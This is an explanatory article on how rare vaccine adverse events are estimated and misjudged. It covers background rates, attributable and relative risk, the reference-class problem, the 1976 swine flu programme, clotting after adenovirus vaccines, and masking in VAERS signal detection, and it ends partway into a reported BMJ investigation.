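# Rare Adverse Events: How Small Vaccine Risks Are Weighed and Misjudged

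## Rare adverse events and how often vaccines cause them

A rare adverse event is a serious illness that follows vaccination in a very small share of recipients, usually fewer than one in 10,000. Vaccines cause some of these illnesses, while others would have occurred anyway and happen to begin in the days or weeks after a dose. Doctors have known for decades that vaccines can cause a few of them, such as severe allergic reactions and, after the live polio vaccine, paralysis. They recognised more after 2020, when health services gave billions of doses of new COVID-19 vaccines, and again after 2023, with the first vaccines against respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common infection of the airways that is dangerous to babies and old people. Because most vaccine recipients are healthy and many are children, regulators and parents pay close attention even to very small risks.

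In the simplest case, a doctor offers a healthy person a vaccine that carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious harm but lowers the person's chance of catching a disease or becoming badly ill with it. Whether to accept depends on how bad and how likely each outcome is, and on harder questions about fear, fairness and responsibility. It also depends on what "1 in 100,000" means. The 100,000 may be doses or people, and the people may be of all ages or only young men. Some of the cases might also have happened without the vaccine.

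### Adverse events, side effects and the background rate

An adverse event is any harm that follows a vaccination, whether or not the vaccine caused it. Someone who breaks a leg a week after a flu jab has had an adverse event. A side effect is a harm the vaccine caused. European regulators use a looser term, "adverse reaction". The European Commission (2009), in *A Guideline on Summary of Product Characteristics*, instructs companies to list a reaction in a product's official information when a causal link is "at least a reasonable possibility", and to leave out events for which nobody suspects one. A reaction listed in a leaflet can therefore later turn out to be a coincidence.

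When a country vaccinates millions of people, some will fall ill soon afterward by coincidence. The background rate is how often an illness occurs without the vaccine in similar people over the same length of time. One such illness is Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system damages the nerves, causing weakness and sometimes paralysis. The Medical Letter, a bulletin for prescribers, reports 3,000 to 6,000 cases a year in the United States. If every American received an injection of salt water on the same day, about 350 to 700 of them would still develop the syndrome within the next six weeks.

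The attributable risk is the rate after vaccination minus the background rate, or the number of extra cases the vaccine causes per dose or per person vaccinated. England's RSV programme illustrates the calculation. In September 2024 the health service began offering Pfizer's vaccine, Abrysvo, to people aged 75 to 79. *Assessing the risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome in older adults* (Stowe, Watson and colleagues, 2025) found 173 hospital patients of about that age with the syndrome over roughly the next six months. Of these, 83 had received the vaccine before they fell ill, including 48 who fell ill within 42 days of vaccination.

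The team then compared the six weeks after each patient's dose with the rest of that patient's time under observation, and found that the illness began 3.34 times as often in those six weeks. Had the vaccine done nothing, about 14 cases (48 divided by 3.34) would have fallen in that window. The rest are the excess:

attributable cases = 48 × (3.34 − 1) / 3.34 = 33.6

A second method, which compared the patients' vaccination records with those of their whole age group, gave an estimate of 33.5 excess cases. The health service had given 1,483,800 doses, so the attributable risk was about 23 cases per million doses, or one in 44,000, with a 95% confidence interval of 17 to 26 per million. Most of the excess cases occurred on days 8 to 21 after vaccination. This timing fits an immune reaction and is part of the evidence for causation.

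The number of cases attributed to the vaccine depends a good deal on the background rate. Those 14 expected cases amount to just under 10 per million people over six weeks. In the whole British population, about 1.5 people in 100,000 develop the syndrome each year, which is fewer than 2 per million in six weeks. An analyst who subtracted the national figure would have attributed some 30 cases per million to the vaccine. The syndrome is more common in old age, and hospital codes probably also include some patients who do not have it, so a fair comparison needs a background rate from the same age group and the same kind of records.

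### Absolute and relative risk

A relative risk is how many times as common an illness is after vaccination as it would otherwise be. An absolute risk is a count of cases among a stated number of people or doses. A headline about the English result could accurately report either that the RSV vaccine more than triples the risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome in the six weeks after the dose or that it adds 23 cases per million doses. The first version leaves out the starting risk. Tripling a risk of 10 per million adds 20 cases per million, whereas tripling a risk of 1 in 100 would add 20,000 per million.

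The gap is even wider for myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle that can follow Pfizer's and Moderna's mRNA COVID-19 vaccines. In their *Systematic Review* of the subject, Liu, Khatchadourian and colleagues (2026) cite a Nordic study of 23 million residents in which men aged 16 to 24 had about five times the usual rate after Pfizer's vaccine and nearly fourteen times after Moderna's. Liu and colleagues put the overall incidence at one to three cases per 100,000 doses.

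Investigators use ratios to judge whether a vaccine causes an illness at all, because a fourteenfold rise is hard to explain as coincidence. A ratio may also apply to other populations better than a count does. Stowe and colleagues think it plausible that the RSV vaccine multiplies whatever risk a person already has. If so, people over 80, whose background risk is probably higher, would have more extra cases per million doses at the same ratio. But someone deciding whether to have the vaccine needs the absolute figure.

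### Per dose and per person

Many vaccines are given in two or three doses, so the risk per dose understates a person's risk over the whole course. *Updated Evidence Base for 2025-2026 Covid-19, RSV, and Influenza Immunizations*, a review of 511 studies by Scott, Abers and colleagues, describes a South Korean study in which 3,709,063 adolescents aged 12 to 19 received 8,135,240 doses of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine. Investigators found 184 cases of myocarditis or of pericarditis, an inflammation of the heart's outer lining. That is 23 cases per million doses, or one in 44,000, but 50 cases per million adolescents, or one in 20,000.

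The risk also varied by dose. The rate per 100,000 was 1.30 after the first dose, 3.10 after the second and 2.76 after the third. Adding these gives roughly 7.2 per 100,000, or one in 14,000, for an adolescent who took all three. The figures "one in 44,000", "one in 20,000" and "one in 14,000" are therefore all correct for the same programme.

Some published percentages have no usable denominator. *Occurrence of Myocarditis in Patients Immunized with Different Types of COVID-19 Vaccines* (Valenzuela-Fuenzalida, Moyano Valarezo and colleagues, 2026) pooled 21 studies and reported a proportion of 22%. The 59 studies in the review include national cohorts of tens of millions of people, but also many reports on a handful of patients, all of whom had myocarditis. The authors warn that the 22% reflects the composition of their samples and does not estimate risk. Reading it as the chance of myocarditis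 after a vaccine would overstate the risk by a factor of several thousand.

### "Rare" and "very rare" in official use

Regulators attach fixed meanings to the words for frequency. The European Medicines Agency, or EMA, prescribes these bands for product information:

- very common: at least 1 in 10
- common: from 1 in 100 up to 1 in 10
- uncommon: from 1 in 1,000 up to 1 in 100
- rare: from 1 in 10,000 up to 1 in 1,000
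- very rare: below 1 in 10,000

Another label, "not known", covers reactions whose frequency nobody can estimate from the data. The imagined vaccine's risk of 1 in 100,000 is well within "very rare", however a patient interprets the phrase. That category has no lower limit, so it includes both a complication that affects one person in 11,000 and one that affects one in 2.7 million, although the first is almost 250 times as frequent.

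The bands also reflect crude incidence rather than attributable risk. Under the European Commission's guideline, companies divide cases by people exposed, without subtracting the rate in a placebo group. If 6% of people have a headache after a vaccine and 5% have one after a placebo, the headache is classed as "common" based on the 6%, though the vaccine accounts for only one case per hundred people. Where sources disagree, the company should normally choose the band with the highest frequency. Both rules make a product look somewhat riskier than it is.

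Even a very rare harm will affect some people if enough are vaccinated. If a vaccine harms 1 in 100,000 recipients, a programme that reaches 10 million people will harm about 100 of them, though each person has a 99.999% chance of avoiding it. Random variation alone could move the total between roughly 80 and 120. Clinical trials are usually too small to detect such a harm. About 22,000 people received Abrysvo in its trials, and about four in five trials of that size would record no cases of a side effect that occurs in 1 in 100,000 people. Most estimates for very rare harms therefore come from health records collected after a vaccine is on the market.

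### Rates for ten complications

Estimates now exist for all the best-known complications, though they vary in quality. History of Vaccines, an educational site run by the College of Physicians of Philadelphia, compiles figures for several childhood and general risks in *Vaccine Injuries Are Real, Rare, and Dwarfed by the Diseases They Prevent* (2026). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published estimates for Guillain-Barré syndrome when it required a warning about the condition for two of the RSV vaccines sold to older adults, Abrysvo and GSK's Arexvy. The FDA (2025) set new figures for the heart complications of mRNA vaccines in June 2025. *Elements of Viral Outbreak Preparedness*, a review, gives rates for the COVID-19 vaccines that use a modified adenovirus, such as AstraZeneca's. The remaining figures are long-standing estimates from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention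 (CDC) and the World Health Organization (WHO).

| Complication and vaccine | Rate and denominator | Groups most affected | Usual outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaphylaxis (severe allergic reaction), vaccines in general | 1.3 per million doses | People with a history of severe allergy | Responds to prompt treatment | History of Vaccines |
| Guillain-Barré syndrome, influenza vaccines | 1–2 extra per million doses, in seasons with any excess | Older adults | Most recover; some keep a lasting weakness | CDC |
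| Guillain-Barré syndrome, RSV vaccines | Extra per million doses: 9 (Abrysvo) and 7 (Arexvy) in the US; 23 (Abrysvo) in England | Measured in people aged 65 and over (US) and 74–79 (England) | As above; about a quarter of all patients may need a ventilator | FDA; Stowe and colleagues |
| Intussusception (a blockage in which the bowel folds into itself), rotavirus vaccines | 10–50 extra per million vaccinated infants | Infants, mostly in the week after dose one or two | Recovery after hospital treatment, sometimes surgery | CDC |
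| Paralytic polio, live oral polio vaccine | About 1 per 2.7 million first doses | Infants at the first dose; people with immune deficiencies | Often permanent paralysis | WHO |
| Blood clots with low platelets, adenovirus-vector COVID-19 vaccines | 7–8 per million first doses | Younger adults | Severe; a substantial minority die | *Elements of Viral Outbreak Preparedness* |
| Myocarditis or pericarditis, mRNA COVID-19 vaccines (2023–24 formula) | Per million doses, background included: 8 at ages 6 months to 64 years; 27 in males aged 12–24 | Males aged 12–24 | Most recover quickly; long-term effects uncertain | FDA |
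| Low platelets (bruising and bleeding), measles-mumps-rubella (MMR) vaccine | 25 per million doses, a high-end estimate | Toddlers | Usually resolves | History of Vaccines |
| Febrile seizures (fits brought on by fever), MMR vaccine | 333 per million doses, a high-end estimate | Toddlers | No lasting harm | History of Vaccines |
| Organ disease resembling yellow fever, yellow fever vaccine | About 3 per million doses; several times higher from age 60 | Older first-time recipients; people with thymus disease | About half die | CDC |

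Under the European labels, febrile seizures, at one in 3,000, are "rare", and all the other events listed are "very rare". Ranking these vaccines by rate alone would put them in the wrong order, because the rates don't reflect severity. Febrile seizures leave no lasting harm, while the organ disease caused by the yellow fever vaccine is a hundred times less frequent but kills about half of those who get it.

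The rates are of different kinds. Those for Guillain-Barré syndrome and intussusception count only cases above the background rate. The FDA's myocarditis figures are crude counts over the first seven days after a dose. The two high-end estimates for the MMR vaccine come from a chart in which History of Vaccines deliberately compared high figures for the vaccine with low figures for measles, so that any error would make the vaccine look worse. The same chart gives 14 allergic reactions per million MMR doses, about ten times the rate for vaccines in general, which is based on 33 confirmed cases in more than 25 million doses.

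Published estimates for Guillain-Barré syndrome after Abrysvo range from 9 to 23 extra cases per million doses, and they seem to differ mainly because of how a case is defined. The FDA's researchers checked medical records to see whether patients had the syndrome. Stowe and colleagues report that the records confirmed 82% of the cases that arose well after vaccination but only 62% of those within six weeks of it. Without this check, the American estimate would have been 18.3 per million instead of 9.0. Doctors who knew of a recent injection may have been too quick to record the syndrome. Alternatively, the illness may be milder or less typical after a vaccine, and so harder to confirm, in which case the lower figure leaves out real side effects. The English team had no access to patients' notes, but they calculate that applying the American confirmation rates would lower their own estimate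 to about 12. They doubt that the bias is that large, because their data showed no excess after influenza or COVID-19 vaccines, where doctors might have made a similar mistake. The evidence so far seems to support a range of roughly 10 to 20 per million. The FDA, working without the English results, concluded that its evidence suggested an increased risk but did not establish causation.

The English finding on influenza vaccines is inconclusive. Stowe and colleagues had 15 cases in the risk window, and the confidence interval for their ratio ran from 0.44 to 1.38. With an interval that wide, the vaccine could still cause one or two extra cases per million.

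Outcomes are less well documented than rates. ContagionLive's *FDA Requires Guillain-Barré Syndrome Warning on 2 RSV Vaccines* notes that most people eventually recover from even severe forms of the syndrome. The elderly do worse than this suggests. Of the 48 English patients who fell ill within six weeks of their RSV vaccination, seven died within 60 days. Liu and colleagues found that most myocarditis patients had short hospital stays and recovered fully, but there was little follow-up beyond three months. The FDA cites a study of about 300 myocarditis patients, some of whom had heart scans soon after diagnosis and again about five months after vaccination. Signs of injury to the heart muscle were common both times and had improved in only some patients. Nobody yet knows whether these signs predict later heart trouble.

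Some of the rates apply only to certain products. The paralysis comes from the weakened live virus in the oral polio vaccine. The injected vaccine, which the United States uses, contains no live virus and cannot cause polio.

Compensation claims offer a rough check on how often vaccines cause harm. According to History of Vaccines, the US compensation programme paid about one person for every million doses distributed between 2006 and 2024, out of more than 5.6 billion. That count can be too high, because about 60% of the payments were settlements in which the government never concluded that the vaccine was to blame, or too low, because some injured people surely never filed a claim. *Major evidence review confirms influenza, COVID-19 and RSV vaccines are safe*, published by the international vaccine alliance Gavi, reports that a September 2026 review of 299 studies by the American Medical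 Association and the University of Minnesota's Vaccine Integrity Project found no new safety concerns about these vaccines.

### Which rate is "my risk"?

A rate describes a group, and every person belongs to many groups. Philosophers of probability call the resulting difficulty the reference-class problem: the chance that someone assigns to a single case depends on the class in which he or she places it, and the facts do not single out one class as the right one. Consider a healthy man of 18 who wants to know his risk of myocarditis or pericarditis from an mRNA vaccine against COVID-19. He can find himself in all of the following groups:

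- people aged 6 months to 64 years, per dose of the 2023–24 formula: 8 cases per million
- people aged 12 to 39, per second dose: 12.6 per million
- males aged 12 to 24, per dose of the 2023–24 formula: 27 per million
- males aged 16 to 25, per dose of the same formula: 38 per million
- men aged 16 to 24, per second dose of the original vaccines: 50 to 60 per million for Pfizer's and 180 to 190 for Moderna's

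The highest figure is more than twenty times the lowest. The estimate for second doses at ages 12 to 39 appears in Zwiers, Grobbee and colleagues (2025), *Clinical Course, Outcomes, and Risk Factors of Myocarditis and Pericarditis*, and the Nordic figures for the original vaccines appear in the review by Liu and colleagues. (In one passage Liu and colleagues give much lower ratios for the same young men, 2.28 and 6.47; the fivefold and fourteenfold increases match the original Nordic report.)

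Some of this spread reflects real differences between vaccines, doses and years, but some comes only from how people are grouped. *FDA finalizes myocarditis label updates for COVID vaccines* (Becker's Hospital Review) quotes letters from April 2025 in which the FDA told manufacturers to print a rate of 38 per million for males aged 16 to 25. The text it approved in June gives 27 per million for males aged 12 to 24. Both versions refer to the same vaccine formula, insurance claims and seven-day window, and both put the overall rate at 8 per million. The headline figure fell by almost a third because the new group added boys aged 12 to 15, whose risk must have been lower, and dropped men aged 25. Before these changes, the label had singled out a third group, ages 12 to 17, according to *FDA Expands Existing Warning On Two COVID-19 Vaccines* (American Society for Clinical Pathology, 2025).

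Summaries can also attribute a rate to the wrong group. The South Korean rates of 1.3 to 3.1 per 100,000 doses cover both sexes, since they match the reported 184 cases only if both are counted. But the abstract of the published review, *Updated Evidence for Covid-19, RSV, and Influenza Vaccines for 2025-2026*, gives them as rates for "male adolescents". Boys accounted for 82% of the cases. If they made up about half of those vaccinated, the rate over the whole vaccine course was about 80 per million for boys and 18 per million for girls, so the abstract understates the risk to boys.

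The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised choosing the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This is sensible, but a narrower group that resembles the young man more closely also contains fewer cases, which makes its statistics less reliable. Suppose researchers isolate 100,000 doses given to men exactly like him and find three cases. The estimate is 30 per million, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6 to 88. Narrowing further would leave a group with no cases, and eventually a group of one person.

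A person estimating his own risk should divide the population only by features known to change that risk, such as age, sex, vaccine brand, dose number and the interval between doses. In a French study described by Scott and colleagues, people who had a third Pfizer dose within 153 days of the second had 6.5 times the odds of myocarditis. Those who waited more than 213 days had 1.6 times the odds, though that estimate was too imprecise to rule out no increase. Zwiers and colleagues observe that researchers know little else about who is at risk. Diet, fitness and family history may matter, but no one can yet say by how much.

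An 18-year-old man considering one updated dose in late 2026 can set aside the Nordic figures, which are for second doses of the original vaccines in 2021. The closest measured groups are the FDA's, with 27 to 38 cases per million, or between one in 37,000 and one in 26,000. These crude counts include cases that would have occurred anyway. The Nordic data imply a background of perhaps 3 or 4 cases per million young men in any given week, which leaves an attributable risk of very roughly 25 to 35 per million. This estimate is for a slightly different vaccine, because the label's rates date from the 2023–24 formula. *FDA approves updated COVID vaccines* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the FDA approved new versions aimed at the XFG strain in August 2026. To weigh the benefits, he will need figures for healthy men of about his age, since preventing hospital stays among 70-year-olds does not lower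 his own risk.

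## Telling a side effect from a coincidence

Doctors can seldom tell by examining a patient whether a vaccine caused the illness. Guillain-Barré syndrome looks much the same whether a vaccine, a stomach infection or something unknown triggered it. Investigators therefore mostly study groups, comparing the rate of illness after vaccination with the background rate.

### What a clinical trial can miss

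In a randomised trial, chance alone decides who gets the vaccine and who gets the placebo, so a difference in illness between the two groups is good evidence of causation. For rare harms, however, trials are too small. Suppose 15,000 people receive a vaccine in a trial and none of them develops a particular illness. If the true risk is p, the chance of seeing no cases among n people is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is close to 3/n, which gives statisticians a shortcut called the rule of three:

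largest risk still compatible with no cases ≈ 3 / 15,000 = 1 in 5,000

If a vaccine harmed one person in 5,000, a trial that vaccinated 15,000 people would find three cases on average, but about one such trial in twenty would find none. To rule out a risk of 1 in 100,000 with the same confidence, a company would need to vaccinate 300,000 volunteers without finding a case.

One case doesn't help much either. *Interpretation of vaccine associated neurological adverse events* (Cauchi, Ball and colleagues, 2021) reports that one of 21,895 recipients in the main trial of Janssen's COVID-19 vaccine had a clot in the veins of the brain together with a low platelet count. Doctors later recognised this combination as a side effect, but at the time, one case in a group that size was compatible with coincidence or with any risk from about 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 900,000.

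If the illness already occurs in the population, the trial has to be larger still. Cauchi and colleagues calculate that a one-year trial would need 150 people in each arm to detect a 50% increase in low back pain, 150,000 for a single unprovoked seizure and 5 million for clots in the veins of the brain. A bigger increase is easier to detect, but nobody runs trials with millions of participants.

### How many cases to expect by chance

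Once a vaccine is in general use, numbers are no longer short, and coincidences become unavoidable. *Is an Increased Risk of Developing Guillain–Barré Syndrome Associated with Seasonal Influenza*, a meta-analysis, puts the background rate of the syndrome at about two cases per 100,000 people a year. If 10 million people receive a vaccine that has no effect on it whatever, the number who develop it in the following six weeks will be about:

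10,000,000 × 2/100,000 × 42/365 = 23

All 23 will have had a recent injection, and some of their doctors will suspect it was the cause. The total will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 4.8 (the square root of 23), so anything from 14 to 33 cases would be unremarkable. Chance alone would produce at least 32 cases about 4% of the time and at least 40 less than 0.1% of the time.

An analyst who treats 32 cases as an excess will catch most harmful vaccines, but not all. If the vaccine causes 1.4 extra cases per million people, the count will reach 32 about four times in five. If it causes 0.5 extra cases per million, the analyst will miss it about three times in four. If the true background rate were three per 100,000, analysts should expect 35 cases, and 32 would not be an excess. Someone who checks a hundred illnesses unrelated to the vaccine in this way should expect four or five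 false alarms.

### Why timing rarely settles a single case

A patient who falls ill two weeks after a vaccination will naturally want to know whether the vaccine was to blame in his or her own case. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the odds:

odds that the vaccine caused it = (caused cases ÷ coincidental cases) × (share of caused cases that begin at that time ÷ share of coincidental cases that begin then)

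Suppose a vaccine causes one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome per million people in the six weeks after the dose, when 2.3 per million would occur anyway. The odds that the vaccine caused a given case in that period are then 1 to 2.3, a probability of 30%. Suppose also that 70% of the cases caused by the vaccine begin between days 8 and 21. Coincidental cases are spread evenly over the six weeks, so a third of them begin in those two weeks. If a patient's illness began on day 14, the timing multiplies the odds by 2.1, which raises the probability only to 48%.

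Other facts about the patient can matter more than the date. *Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination*, an Italian study, compared 140 patients with 308 people who had come to the same hospitals with other acute conditions. Gastrointestinal infections were associated with nearly 24 times the odds of the syndrome, and influenza vaccination with 3.8 times. If the patient also had food poisoning shortly before, and the vaccine adds the same small risk for everyone, the probability that the vaccine was responsible falls to about one in twenty.

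The same calculation can give strong evidence that a vaccine is the cause when the excess is large. In England's RSV programme, about 70% of the cases in the six weeks after a dose were due to the vaccine, even without considering the exact day each case began. The evidence is clearer still for anaphylaxis. Even if one person in 1,000 had an attack every year, only about 0.03 per million would have one by coincidence in the 15 minutes after an injection. The observed rate is 1.3 cases per million doses, most of them within minutes, so an attack in the clinic is almost certainly a side effect.

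### Looking for an excess

The simplest way to search for a side effect in a whole population is an observed-to-expected comparison, which repeats the arithmetic of the 23 cases with real data. Investigators first decide which diagnoses count and how many days after a dose to include. They then count the doses given to each age group and sex, multiply each count by that group's background rate and by the length of that period, and add up the results. The total is the expected number of cases, which they compare with the number observed.

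British data on AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine show how this works. Clots in the veins that drain the brain ordinarily affect 10 to 20 people per million a year. At that rate, the 24.6 million people who had received a first dose by 9 June 2021 would have had 19 to 38 cases within 28 days of it. Cauchi and colleagues report 140, counting only patients who also had low platelets. Some people had not yet reached day 28, so the expected figure is, if anything, too high.

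Most results are less lopsided, and for these a poorly chosen background rate can create a false excess or hide a real one. In France in the 1990s, doctors reported multiple sclerosis and similar illnesses after hepatitis B vaccination. The campaign had reached a disproportionate number of adolescents and young adults, the age groups in which these illnesses most often begin. Cauchi and colleagues note that a few later studies found an association but most did not, and that recent meta-analyses support the conclusion that there is none.

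A self-controlled case series, the first method in the English RSV study, includes only people who had the illness and compares different periods of each person's life, so it doesn't require an outside comparison group. In a hypothetical example, 50 patients were all vaccinated at some point during a year of observation. Ten fell ill in the 42 days after their dose, or 0.24 a day, and 40 fell ill in the other 323 days, or 0.12 a day. The ratio is about 1.9. Because the comparison is within each patient, anything that stays constant, such as sex, genes or a chronic disease, cannot distort the ratio.

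Risks that change during the year can still distort the results. *Guillain-Barré Syndrome and Adjuvanted Pandemic Influenza A (H1N1) 2009 Vaccines* applied the method to 303 patients in seven European countries, 99 of whom had received a pandemic vaccine. At first the syndrome seemed 3.5 times as common after vaccination. But vaccination campaigns coincide with the season for infections that can themselves trigger the syndrome, and adjusting for calendar time lowered the ratio to 2.0. Patients who have had the syndrome may also avoid vaccination afterwards, which makes the unvaccinated time after an illness a poor comparison. Correcting for this as well gave a ratio of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.1 to 3.2, so the two corrections together removed nearly two-thirds of the apparent increase.

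### The swine flu programme of 1976

The best-known attempt to attribute a rare harm to a vaccine began with an influenza outbreak at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. In February 1976 laboratories identified a new influenza virus in recruits there, and more than 200 had caught it from one another. The virus resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, and people under 50 had no antibodies to it. President Gerald Ford accepted a CDC proposal to make enough vaccine for the entire U.S. population.

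*Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) is an insiders' account. David Sencer directed the CDC at the time and lost his post over the affair, so the authors have a stake in how readers judge the program. They recall that manufacturers refused to release the vaccine until the government agreed to cover injury claims. Many people took this to mean that something was wrong with the vaccine, and the authors believe the public was then ready to blame it for any illness that followed.

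Vaccination began in October. Within days, three elderly people died after receiving their injections at the same clinic. Investigators found no causal link, and the newsreader Walter Cronkite rebuked his colleagues on television for sensationalising coincidences. About 5% of people over 65 die each year, so if 100,000 of them have a vaccination on one day, some 14 will die within the next 24 hours whatever the injection contains. (Daniel Bernoulli was already allowing for ordinary deaths in his work on smallpox inoculation in 1760.)

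Guillain-Barré syndrome was harder to judge, because doctors had by then described more than 50 events that sometimes preceded it, including viral infections and lightning strikes. The CDC had also set up unusually active surveillance for side effects, so epidemiologists had to ask whether the vaccine was causing more cases or the surveillance was finding cases that would otherwise have been missed. Most concluded that the excess was real. The feared pandemic had not appeared, and on 16 December, after 45 million people had been vaccinated in ten weeks, officials suspended the programme. It never resumed in its original form.

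Lawrence Schonberger and his colleagues at the CDC published the full count in 1979, with 1,098 cases of the syndrome from October 1976 to January 1977. Of the patients, 532 had received the vaccine before they fell ill and 543 had not. Only about a fifth of Americans had been vaccinated, but they accounted for about half of the cases. Among vaccinated adults, the illness was 7.6 times as common as expected in the first six weeks after vaccination, and the attributable risk was just under one case per 100,000 people vaccinated.

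Critics said that neurologists who had read about the suspected link may have been too quick to diagnose the syndrome in vaccinated patients, a doubt that also applies to the RSV figures. Alexander Langmuir, a former chief epidemiologist of the CDC, and four colleagues re-examined the cases in 1984 and divided them by severity. Cases with extensive paralysis clustered in the weeks after vaccination, but cases with limited weakness did not, which suggests that many of the limited cases were coincidences that doctors had reported because of the publicity. When the team attributed only extensive cases to the vaccine, the estimated risk fell to between 4.9 and 5.9 per million, or 211 to 246 cases in all.

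Thomas Safranek and colleagues went back to the original medical records in Michigan and Minnesota and published their findings in 1991. With stricter diagnoses, they still found the syndrome 7.1 times as common in the six weeks after vaccination, with 8.6 extra cases per million in one state and 9.7 in the other. They found no increase after six weeks. In 2003 a committee of the US Institute of Medicine accepted that the 1976 vaccine had caused the syndrome in adults. Different investigators, using different case definitions and records, found excesses within a factor of two of each other, so biased reporting cannot explain most of the increase. Nobody has established what in the vaccine was responsible.

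Later influenza vaccines have carried a far smaller risk, if any. *Vaccine Hesitancy*, a historical review, reports findings ranging from no proven link to one extra case per million people vaccinated. A self-controlled study of the seasons from 2010 to 2014, cited by Cauchi and colleagues, found a ratio of 1.02. The Italian study found a ratio of 2.1 and estimated two to five extra cases per million. With so few cases, small differences in method and season can easily produce such a spread.

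### Clotting with low platelets

In 1976 investigators had to detect an excess of a familiar illness, but in early 2021 doctors treating recipients of AstraZeneca's vaccine saw an illness that was new to almost all of them. Patients had clots, often in unusual places such as the veins of the brain, even though they had very few platelets, the blood cells that form clots, and a shortage of platelets usually causes bleeding. Doctors in Norway described five such patients among roughly 130,000 vaccinated people. All five had fallen ill seven to ten days after their first dose.

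The cases resembled a known reaction to the blood thinner heparin. The drug occasionally provokes antibodies against platelet factor 4 (PF4), a protein that platelets release. The antibodies bind to PF4 and activate platelets, which are used up as they form clots. When laboratories in Germany, Norway and Britain tested the vaccinated patients, nearly all had strong antibodies against PF4, although they had not taken heparin. Almost no coincidental cases would combine these clots, low platelets, this antibody and onset a week or two after a dose, so by Bayes' rule even a few such cases were strong evidence of a side effect. A few were enough to convince most specialists, whereas Guillain-Barré syndrome had required hundreds. By June 2021, Britain had recorded 390 cases and 67 deaths.

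Later research has explained much of the mechanism. In February 2026, a team led by Jing Jing Wang, Tom Gordon and Andreas Greinacher reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the immune response probably begins with protein VII, a protein inside the adenovirus, part of which resembles PF4. As immune cells multiply, their antibody genes mutate at random. In people with certain inherited versions of one antibody gene, a single mutation can replace a positively charged building block in the antibody with a negatively charged one, and the antibody then binds to PF4, which is strongly positive. Many people carry these gene versions, but the mutation happens by chance, which helps explain why so few recipients fell ill and why doctors could not predict who would.

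The work also explains why mRNA vaccines, which contain no adenovirus, do not share the problem, and it gives vaccine designers a specific protein to alter. But such antibodies can have other causes. Doctors have found the same disorder after ordinary adenovirus infections, and in 2025 some of the same researchers described patients who had similar antibodies and recurrent clots for years because of an abnormal clone of immune cells. Such patients are extremely rare, so a positive test soon after an adenovirus vaccine still points strongly to the vaccine.

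### Spontaneous reports and masking

Doctors often notice a new side effect first through spontaneous reports, which anyone can submit. In the United States, these reports go to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS). The BMJ's *Is the US’s Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System broken?* explains that doctors and patients report voluntarily, while manufacturers must report every adverse event they learn of. Staff code the symptoms, and software searches for combinations of vaccine and illness that people report unusually often. Researchers then investigate these combinations, called safety signals, using records from other systems. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2025) describes VAERS as a repository of unconfirmed reports that serves as an early warning.

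The number of reports is a poor measure of how common an illness is, because most events go unreported and publicity can greatly increase the number that are reported. The biostatistician Jeffrey Morris told Undark (2025) that people reported almost everything more often in 2021 than ever before, including sunburn and broken bones. After the 1976 programme stopped, a clinic in Rochester, New York, began recording patients' concerns about the vaccine. Cauchi and colleagues note that the clinic found symptoms without nerve damage far more often than Guillain-Barré syndrome.

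Analysts therefore compare proportions. The proportional reporting ratio is the share of reports about one vaccine that mention an illness, divided by the share of other reports that mention it. If greater enthusiasm for reporting doubles the number of reports for every illness, the ratio stays the same. It can still mislead if publicity increases reports of one illness more than others. *Pharmacovigilance-based 12-year post-marketing safety analysis of quadrivalent influenza vaccines in children* found a signal for Guillain-Barré syndrome, with a related ratio of 1.71. Its authors attribute the signal mainly to heightened reporting.

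The ratio also fails when the comparison group contains another vaccine with the same side effect. This problem is called masking. Suppose 100,000 reports arrive, and two similar vaccines supply 45% each:

| Reports about | Total | Mentioning the illness | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine A | 45,000 | 900 | 2% |
| Vaccine B | 45,000 | 900 | 2% |
| All other vaccines | 10,000 | 50 | 0.5% |

An analyst who compares vaccine A with all other reports finds the illness in 950 of those 55,000, or 1.73%. The ratio is 2 / 1.73, or about 1.2, which nobody would investigate. Comparing vaccine A with only the unrelated vaccines gives a ratio of 4, but that comparison is fair only if the unrelated vaccines went to similar people. If most of them went to small children, any mainly adult illness would stand out after vaccine A.

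The FDA used a different method, empirical Bayes, which compares the number of reports for each vaccine-event pair with the number expected from the whole database. In the example, 1.85% of all reports mention the illness, so the expected number for vaccine A is 832.5. The observed 900 gives a ratio of only 1.08. A vaccine that supplies 45% of all reports cannot have a ratio above 1 / 0.45, or 2.2, even if every report of the illness concerns that vaccine. For both vaccines together, the maximum is 1.1, below the threshold of 2 that analysts commonly use.

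Fung (2026), in *When statistical models fail*, notes that COVID-19 vaccines accounted for more than 90% of reports during the pandemic. Fung adds that two other features of the FDA's method reduce false alarms but also make real signals harder to see. The method pulls each ratio towards 1, and it averages the possible values in a way that dampens large ones.

### The BMJ investigation

In September 2026 the journalist David Willman reported in *The BMJ* that US officials had known about the masking problem but relied on the method anyway. His evidence was largely internal emails. According to StudyFinds' *FDA Warned COVID Vaccine Safety Tool Was Broken* (2026), the FDA medical officer Ana Szarfman warned colleagues in early 2021 and proposed a better analysis, and her superiors told her to stop sending her results. She had worked with William DuMouchel, the statistician who devised the FDA's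 formula. A Senate subcommittee chaired by the Republican Ron Johnson had made similar allegations in April. The subcommittee said in its interim report that Szarfman's corrected method had found "dozens of statistically significant safety signals", according to Lucas's *Senate Report* (2026).

The FDA's method was supposed to have a backup. Wiseman, a critic of the agencies who testified to the Senate, points out that the CDC's written procedures required it to calculate proportional reporting ratios. StudyFinds reports that the CDC did not calculate them until 2022, more than a year after vaccination began. For 13 weeks in a row that year, the CDC's ratios flagged myocarditis, facial paralysis and ringing in the ears, while the FDA's method flagged none of them. Officials defended their reliance on the FDA's method. Rochelle Walensky, then director of the CDC, called it "a more robust technique".

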